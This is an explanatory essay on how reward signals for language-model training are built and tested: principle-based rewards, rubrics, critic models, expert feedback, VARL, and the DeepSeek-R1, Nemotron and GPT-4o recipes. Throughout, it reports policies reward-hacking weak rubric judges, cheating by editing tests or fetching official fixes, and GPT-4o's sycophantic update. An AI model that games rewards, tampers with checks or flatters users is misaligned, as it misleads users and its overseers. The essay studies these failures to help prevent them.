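Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released in September 2025, starts from written reviews of answers. More than 7,000 people wrote these reviews for a public dataset, with up to three per answer. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, split each review into principles that the answer either satisfied or didn't, and had to quote the words in the review that supported each verdict.

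The reviewer of the loop repair had asked for comments in the code, for example, and DeepSeek-V3 turned this into the verdict "includes inline comments: no". The reward model learns to predict such verdicts. It reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and replies Yes or No. The reward is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two replies:

$$\text{reward} = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

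Suppose the policy writes two new repairs, and the reward model, asked only about comments, gives the uncommented one a 10% chance of a Yes and the commented one a 90% chance. Their rewards are −2.2 and +2.2, so training makes the commented repair more likely. A friendlier explanation might have won the uncommented repair an overall comparison, but it should matter much less here. The policy never sees the principle, so it has to learn to comment its code without being told. An overall preference teaches that habit only when nothing else about the answers outweighs the comments.

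Wang and colleagues reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They dropped "helpfulness" as too general, removed verdicts of "partially", and kept a principle only if other reviewers of the same answer had raised something similar. Requiring this agreement protects the reward model from one person's quirks, but it also discards real faults that only one careful reviewer noticed. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted verdicts against the reviews, and their majority vote matched 88.9% of them.

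### Did the narrower questions help?

Wang and colleagues compared their reward models with an ordinary reward model trained on overall preferences between the same answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model can pick the correct answer. PrincipleBench, which the team built, has 487 comparisons of answers on single qualities such as clarity or lack of repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
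|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Principles, immediate answer | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Principles, reasoning before the answer | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The score of 81.4 was the highest on the JudgeBench leaderboard on 24 September 2025. Part of the improvement came from choosing a suitable principle for each category of question. When the team used "accuracy of information" for every category, the faster model's JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, only two points above the ordinary reward model's.

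The team then trained Qwen3-32B with the reasoning version, which raised its score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the ordinary reward model raised it to 47.5. But Arena Hard v2 consists mainly of coding and mathematics questions, and the reasoning version was the worst of the three at judging single qualities. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason focus on correctness. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better checking of answers rather than more precise judgement of what people prefer. On WildBench, which covers a broader range of requests, the reasoning version produced a smaller gain (67.6 to 70.3), but the ordinary reward model produced no gain at all.

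A policy can still overdo a principle. Raising the chance of a Yes from 99% to 99.9% increases the reward slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the policy keeps learning when all its answers are good. But the extra reward could also lead the policy to comment every line of code, since that makes a Yes more certain. Because each training example uses only one principle, a well-commented program that crashes can earn full marks for its comments unless a verifier gates the reward.

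### Asking many questions about one answer

A rubric is a list of such questions for a particular prompt, usually with a weight for each. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is roughly the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote between 10 and 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing, planning and scheduling. They first worked out what the user wanted, so that the criteria could include requirements the prompt didn't state.

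The author also tested the judge on each criterion by editing an answer so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the author had to specify that only repeated stressed consonants at the start of words counted.

After training on these rubrics, a model with four billion parameters met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on new prompts. Its scores on two outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. It learned to keep track of many requirements at once. A rater giving an overall preference can easily miss the difference between an answer that meets 28 of 30 requirements and one that meets 25, whereas a rubric gives the first a higher reward. The study comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial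 interest in expert-written rubrics.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in this approach in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, an existing collection. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models checked the criteria the policy had just started getting credit for.

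The share of new medical credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way as the smaller policy did.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. Some answers met only part of a criterion, for instance by naming a drug without the required dose. Some only implied the required statement, and others mentioned the right subject without making the required claim. The two judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

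Even after training with the strong judge, models that scored answers by the rubric rated the trained policy above the original, while models that compared the answers without a rubric ranked the original higher. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that check whether something is present, and no criterion in these datasets had a negative weight. A policy can therefore meet more criteria by adding claims, and it loses no points for false ones unless a criterion mentions them. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as correlational. The rubrics in Mehta and colleagues' study do include penalties, which might help, but neither study compared rubrics with and without penalties.

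*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some of a rubric's criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list, but it can't add criteria that the rubric's writer forgot. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubrics before training begins.

A rubric also passes its writer's priorities on to the model trained with it. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rubrics from GPT-5 gave an eight-billion-parameter model broader coverage on research tasks, while rubrics from another source helped it more with general reasoning.

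### Letting the critic choose the criteria

It is hard to list the criteria for judging a poem or a speech in advance. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had the reward model generate its own criteria. The model, which comes from Alibaba, reads two pieces of writing, states the principles that matter for the request, critiques both pieces and scores each from 0 to 10. The team trained it on pairs that people had already compared, and rewarded it for giving the higher score to the piece people preferred.

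During the writer's training, the critic compared one randomly chosen piece from each group with the others in that group. Each of the other pieces got +1 if it won and −1 otherwise. Only the result of each comparison counted, so the scale of the critic's scores didn't matter.

The main benefit of training the writer with the critic was less padding. A copy trained with an ordinary reward model produced pieces that were 45% longer on average, with about seven times as much text explaining or praising the piece itself. Its output also sometimes degenerated into gibberish, yet it scored higher than the critic-trained writer on the public benchmark WritingBench (8.87 against 8.29). The critic-trained writer did better on the team's own test (3.84 against 2.83), whose scorer agreed well with human judgements.

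The human evidence is weaker. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that had already learned to write from examples. Across 166 pairs of pieces, people preferred the critic-trained version 28 times and the other version 18 times, and saw no clear difference in the remaining 120. Chance could easily produce a gap that small.

The critic was also less accurate than the ordinary reward model, agreeing with people on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs compared with 64.7%. Accuracy therefore can't explain its advantage, but its mistakes may be harder to exploit. The critic may not base its choices on its principles, since its training checked only which of two pieces it chose. A writer could learn to match the critic's stock phrases about vivid imagery, for example. Comparing pieces within a group also can't penalise a fault they all share.

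### Going back to the expert

All these reward models can become outdated, because the policy keeps producing answers unlike those that people reviewed. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to update the reward model without asking an expert to score every answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment. Stronger Claude Opus models served as the experts, writing a detailed review of each answer they were given and scoring it out of 100.

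In the basic procedure, a weaker model stands in for the expert:

1. Train the policy against the stand-in's scores for 50 steps.
2. Ask the expert to score about 100 new answers.
3. If the expert's average score hasn't fallen clearly, continue training.
4. If it has, collect fresh reviews, update the stand-in and resume.

Timing matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse once it had happened. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

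$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{final score}-\text{starting score}}{\text{score after training on the expert directly}-\text{starting score}}$$

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. Recovering 80% of the improvement in stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

| Task | How the stand-in used the expert's reviews | Share recovered | Expert reviews, compared with direct training |
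|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Not at all | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | As a rubric in its instructions | Up to 35% | About 1/50 |
| Stories | As training data | About 80% | As few as 1/20 |
| Stories | As a larger set of training data | 100% | About 1/3 |
| Plans | Not at all | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Plans | As a rubric in its instructions | About 35% | About 1/30 |
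| Plans | As training data | 100% | About 1/10 |

The rubrics captured only part of the expert's judgement, and for the plans they did no better than the unaided stand-in. Training the stand-in on the reviews worked much better. That version also updated the stand-in every few hundred steps, without needing to wait for a decline.

The written criticism seems to have been more useful than the score. A stand-in that learned from the expert's criticism alone did as well as one that learned from both. With a stand-in that learned only from the scores, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. The comparison is imperfect because the score-only stand-in produced a number directly, while the others wrote a critique first, which may have improved their judgements. Still, it supports the idea that a policy can learn things from an expert's reasons that it can't learn from a bare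 preference, such as why a story's ending fails to follow from its beginning.

Direct training on stories used about 150,000 reviews, so even a twentieth of that is about 7,500, or 1,250 hours of work for a human editor spending ten minutes on each. In the rubric version, most of the reviews were used to detect over-optimisation and choose between rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign of over-optimisation that needs no outside judge. They measured how likely the policy would be, without the rubric, to write the answers it gives with the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until about the end.

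Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a single AI expert is more consistent than a group of people. Their policies also learned to exploit the stand-in between updates. In one run, the stories suddenly grew much longer and switched between languages.

Even when the policy trained directly on the expert's own scores, its output eventually collapsed into a narrow range, and Ye and Benton had to stop the run by hand. An expert who scores stories one at a time can't tell when they have become nearly the same.

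### Comparing the policy's work with people's

*Right in the Right Way* (July 2026) addresses this problem by using examples of human work instead of opinions about the policy's output. Its method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies the verifier's score by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer.

The second model, called the discriminator, keeps learning as the policy changes. For any feature of an answer, the best possible discriminator would estimate:

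$$P(\text{a person wrote it}) = \frac{\text{frequency in people's answers}}{\text{frequency in people's answers}+\text{frequency in the policy's}}$$

The discriminator discourages collapse by giving lower scores to stories with features the policy overuses. In the study's story-writing experiment, a policy trained only to win comparisons gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. If the discriminator's score depended only on tone, an ominous story would get 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other story about 0.64. The policy would then score higher by varying its tone, even if every ominous story was good.

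For its bug-fixing experiment, *Right in the Right Way* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty programs from coding competitions, each with tests and a human-written repair. The prompt included an instruction to correct the code without rewriting it from scratch. Training with VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits were about as small as people's. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite the instruction. Two other versions, one trained to imitate the human repairs and one rewarded only by the discriminator, made small edits but hardly improved at fixing bugs.

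One faulty program stored the result of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and used the wrong symbol for powers. The VARL policy corrected those lines and left the rest alone. The imitator fixed the powers but missed the sorting error. The policy trained only on tests wrote a new program, which was also wrong.

The agent has to learn to change little of the original program, so that its owner can check the repair more easily. Overall preference ratings may not teach this, because a rater who sees only two finished programs can't tell how much of the original each one kept. However, the evaluation measured the size of the edits, not whether programmers preferred the repairs.

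A policy can exploit the discriminator by copying features that are typical of human work but have little to do with quality. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as each model adapted to the other. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier, but the developer then has to decide in advance which features matter.

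Another risk is that the examples contain bad habits. In an arithmetic task where the policy could cheat by editing its own test, the examples came from another AI model, and 10% of them involved cheating. VARL still kept cheating to about 1% of answers, compared with more than 96% after ordinary training on the test. If most of the examples had involved cheating, the discriminator would have been unlikely to learn to mark it down. The method also needs a lot of finished work to learn from. Programming competitions and writing forums provide that, but a new kind of task may have no human examples to copy.

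## What do developers' training recipes and one withdrawn update show?

Most of the experiments so far used small models and tried to change one thing at a time. Developers of large models usually publish the whole training recipe, with scores for the finished model and sometimes for intermediate versions. A recipe shows which problems the developer was trying to avoid. Because many things changed together, it can't show on its own which reward produced which skill, but the intermediate scores sometimes narrow down the causes.

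### DeepSeek-R1 and its last 400 steps

DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. First, it taught a base model to imitate several thousand readable worked solutions. Second, it trained that model by reinforcement learning on tasks that rules could score. Third, it used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work, and taught the base model to imitate both sets. Fourth, it trained the new model by reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, using preference rewards only in the last 400.

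*DeepSeek-R1* lists the tasks that rules could score: 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming competition questions, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The science questions gave the weakest signal because the model chose from four to eight options and could sometimes guess right.

For general prompts, DeepSeek-AI used two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on DeepSeek-V3's judgements and applied it only to the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to the reasoning as well as the summary. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the response.

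DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them during large-scale training and that retraining them takes a lot of computing. It limited their use on general prompts for a similar reason. In a training run with the helpfulness reward, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The helpfulness model had not learned to judge reasoning because its training prompts contained no reasoning tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly found that long chat training lowered their model's mathematics scores.

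### What did the preference rewards add?

DeepSeek-AI published scores for each stage. R1-Zero, in the first column, is the separate model that learned only from rules.

| Test | R1-Zero | First imitation | Rule-based training | Second imitation | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
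| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. The earlier stage of rule-based training had raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The last 400 steps are therefore the most likely source of most of the improvement in chat. But these scores don't isolate the effect of the preference rewards, because the general prompts began at the same time, and Yin and colleagues found that chat prompts can matter more than the scorer.

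Another reason to discount the Arena-Hard gain is that DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's own instructions for judges, so the policy was learning to satisfy roughly the test's criteria. People did like the finished model, though. On 24 January 2025 it shared first place on Chatbot Arena in a ranking of users' votes that corrects for length and formatting.

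The effect on coding is less clear. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the last stage, although DeepSeek-AI's warning curve showed Codeforces performance falling under the helpfulness reward. Perhaps the rating rose by more than 283 points during the first 1,300 steps, which used only rule-based rewards, and then fell somewhat during the last 400. The published scores don't include the model at step 1,300, so this explanation can't be checked against them.

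*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training the model cost $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and the imitation data. If every step cost about the same, a control run repeating the last 400 steps without preference rewards would have cost less than $20,000.

DeepSeek-AI did run such a comparison for the score that rewards keeping to one language, using a small model of seven billion parameters that also tended to mix languages. Without the score, the mixing got worse as training went on. With it, the model's language stayed stable, and it did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in coding.

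R1-Zero also beat the finished model on GPQA, 75.8 to 71.5, despite being far worse at chat. The comparison can't show how much of that gap came from the preference rewards used to make the finished model more pleasant to use, because R1-Zero also used more than twice as much computing time for reinforcement learning and never went through the imitation stages.

### NVIDIA moves preferences out of the last stage

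NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes imitation first, then reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and human-feedback training last. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps this order but adds a separate stage for software engineering, because attempts at those tasks take much longer to generate. NVIDIA put human feedback last to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interactions.

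*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than NVIDIA's earlier separate stages. It cites benchmark scores that rose steadily while Nano trained. Those scores show that joint training worked, but NVIDIA would need a matching run in stages, like Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of training orders, to show that it worked better. Nano and Super also kept human feedback in a separate stage, so their success is little evidence of how adding preferences to the joint mix would work.

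NVIDIA found that joint training of its largest model across about 15 areas, including chat and safety as well as mathematics and code, diluted the signal for each area and made the areas hard to balance (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Each step used 8,192 answers, 16 for each of 512 prompts. With equal shares, each area would have had about 34 prompts per step.

So it trained more than ten specialised copies, called teachers, each with its own recipe. The main model, the student, then wrote its own answers, and the teacher for that area scored every token:

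$$\text{advantage of a token} = \log p_{\text{teacher}} - \log p_{\text{student}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability each model gives the token at that point in the answer. If the student gives a token a 30% chance and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10%, the advantage is −1.10. A verifier usually gives one number for a whole answer, whereas here the student gets a number for every token.

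Here the verifier and the reward model shape separate teachers, rather than being combined through a sum, a gate, a division by task or a sequence of stages. The student learns from the teachers' probabilities, so nobody has to put a pass mark and a rating on the same scale. The trainer still has to decide how much weight each area gets. The student can also learn a bad habit that a teacher picked up from its reward model, since nothing in the formula distinguishes it from a good one.

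### Preferences as a safeguard, and a safeguard for preferences

NVIDIA trained the chat teacher with human-feedback methods and a reward model that compares two replies. The company observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller, so it built the reward model from Ultra. This reward model can also follow stated principles. When a round of training exposed a weakness, the team could adjust those principles without training a new reward model.

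This agrees with some of Pan and colleagues' results but not with the 2022 scaling study, which compared policies at equal distances from their starting points. The disagreement may be because NVIDIA's larger models moved further from theirs.

NVIDIA trained its teacher for instruction following and factuality mostly on tasks scored by programs and AI judges. It added human-feedback data so that the policy wouldn't overfit to those tasks and lose its general helpfulness. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, had limited its use of preference rewards because they could damage reasoning. Both choices are sensible if each signal corrects some of the faults that the other encourages, but neither report measures how well the second signal prevented those faults.

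NVIDIA also had to protect its outcome scores. The software engineering teacher earned its reward by passing hidden tests, and it could have cheated by finding the official fix in the project's history. NVIDIA therefore deleted all later versions from the teacher's copy of the project and blocked the commands that could download them. For competitive programming, NVIDIA dropped problems that the model already solved in all eight attempts, because these would have produced tied groups. Training on the remaining 3,500 or so problems raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 2.4 points.

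| Test | After imitation | After joint training | Finished model | Specialised teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| OmniScience (avoiding invented answers) | 4.8 | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 53.3 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |

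The joint stage greatly improved instruction following and barely changed mathematics and coding, where the model was already strong. Learning from the teachers then closed 80% of the remaining gap on OmniScience but only 32% on LiveCodeBench. None of the tests in NVIDIA's stage-by-stage results measures which chat replies people prefer, so those results can't show what the chat teacher added. NVIDIA did test leaving out a short imitation stage that came before the student learned from the teachers. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the student scored 46.7 with that stage and 35.3 without it. A similar pair of runs with and without the chat teacher would show whether it led to replies people prefer.

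A developer can also leave preferences out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a language model that both finished training with verifiable rewards alone. Its developers reasoned that a program could check the answers to every prompt in their training set, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might dominate the updates. Their reasoning fits Tulu 3's results on arithmetic, but using only verifiable rewards leaves the final stage with no direct way to reward clarity.

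### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a reward mix that failed after release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

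OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May described the rewards in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and how it weights these signals shapes the result. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory, which lets it use information from earlier conversations, and how the model handled fresh data.

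Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes like these could still cause harm together. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Two changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 0.1 ahead, but both together put the flattering reply 0.1 ahead, so training reinforces it. Not all of OpenAI's changes were rewards, so the real interaction was probably more complicated.

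### What did OpenAI know, and what did it suspect?

OpenAI could state as fact that it added the thumbs signal, that the released model was more sycophantic, and that no test in its release process tracked sycophancy. It is much more tentative about the cause. Its early assessment is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

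The two accounts also emphasize different causes of the sycophancy, short-term feedback in the first and several changes in the second. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could train the update again without the thumbs signal, train the previous version with only that signal added, and measure sycophancy in both. Neither account reports such runs or gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

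The proposed mechanism is plausible and fits Wen and colleagues' programming results. Giving a thumbs-up takes even less effort than the ten-minute checks in their study, and the rater may be judging advice about their own life with no answer key. But evidence that approval can mislead in general doesn't show that the thumbs-up signal caused this failure.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy partly as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look preferable without giving better responses. By that description, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking. It is hard to detect because developers would normally rely on those same evaluators to judge the model's quality.

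### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran safety tests, automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and trials with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' positive response and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

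OpenAI judged the user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to the reward. That overlap is a weakness for any reward mix, because a policy that learns to collect thumbs-ups should do well on the test whether its answers have improved or only become more flattering. The trials also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, which can also favour a flattering model in the short run.

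OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try models earlier and explain known limitations when announcing updates. In the first account, it had also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. That choice is the least convincing of these remedies, because a user can prefer a flattering personality and still get bad advice from it.

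### Taking out one signal at a time

These cases support a simple check, which is to retrain the model without one of the signals. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a similar experiment with training data. It notes that most published recipes show what a mixture of datasets adds, but not what a single dataset adds. The study therefore trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for one base model, each on a different set of tasks, and ran the same tests on the adapters and the base model under the same settings.

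The software engineering adapter raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Some gains were unexpected. An adapter trained only on single requests gained 8.3 points on MultiChallenge, which tests whole conversations. The base model had tended to answer the latest message without following conditions the user had set earlier, but with the adapter it followed them. The rewards came from verifiers and graded rubrics, so the study doesn't measure human ratings, but the same design would work for them.

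In the invented business-plan example, each change is harmless alone, so adding signals one by one would not have revealed the flattery. Removing them one by one from the full mix would. With three changes, this takes four runs, one with the full mix and three that each leave out a different change. Testing every combination would take eight. The results can still be hard to interpret. In the business-plan example, removing either change stops the flattery, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

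The trainer also has to keep the amount of training equal across runs. If the run without preferences is 400 steps shorter, any difference in results could come from the missing steps. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the number of chat answers in two of their runs.

Scores for separate skills matter for the same reason. In DeepSeek-R1's last stage, nearly all the published scores rose or held steady, but Chinese SimpleQA fell from 66.9 to 63.7. An average over all the tests would have hidden this drop. Some skills also need a second score. A model that declined every question would never invent an answer, so a high mark on the part of OmniScience that tests for invented answers means little without a measure of how many questions the model answers correctly. During training, NVIDIA adjusted its reward for declining to balance the two.

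### Comparing approval with correctness

On some tasks, a developer can collect people's verdicts and also check the answers. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that people approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

$$\text{approval} = c\,h + (1-c)\,f$$

Approval can rise because the policy is right more often, because it explains right answers better, or because it makes wrong answers more convincing. In this invented example, two policies reach the same approval rate in very different ways:

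| Policy | Correct | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Learned the task | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Learned to persuade | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |

A developer can't distinguish the two trained policies with a trial that records only approval. The developer needs to measure $f$ on the same problems before and after training. Otherwise, if a policy learns to solve the easy problems, its remaining mistakes will be on hard ones, and people may accept more of those mistakes simply because the errors are harder to spot.

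When an AI judge supplies the reward, a more trusted judge can replace the answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares a training judge with a reference judge on the same new answers, one criterion at a time, to see whether their agreement predicts how well the policy turns out. The study doesn't examine which errors cause which results, the important question for sycophancy. Suppose one judge wrongly approves ten answers in a hundred at random, and another wrongly approves ten because they flatter the user. Both are equally accurate, but the second rewards the policy for flattery.

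These comparisons are easiest in mathematics and code, where flattery may matter least. A tester can get closer to the GPT-4o problem by asking factual questions twice, once plainly and once with the user confidently stating a wrong answer, and counting how often the model accepts the wrong answer. This test needs no human raters and can run before every release. It won't catch a model that praises a bad poem or encourages someone to quit their job on impulse, because those prompts have no correct answer to check against. OpenAI's best warning of such behavior in April 2025 was a few testers' impression that something was off.
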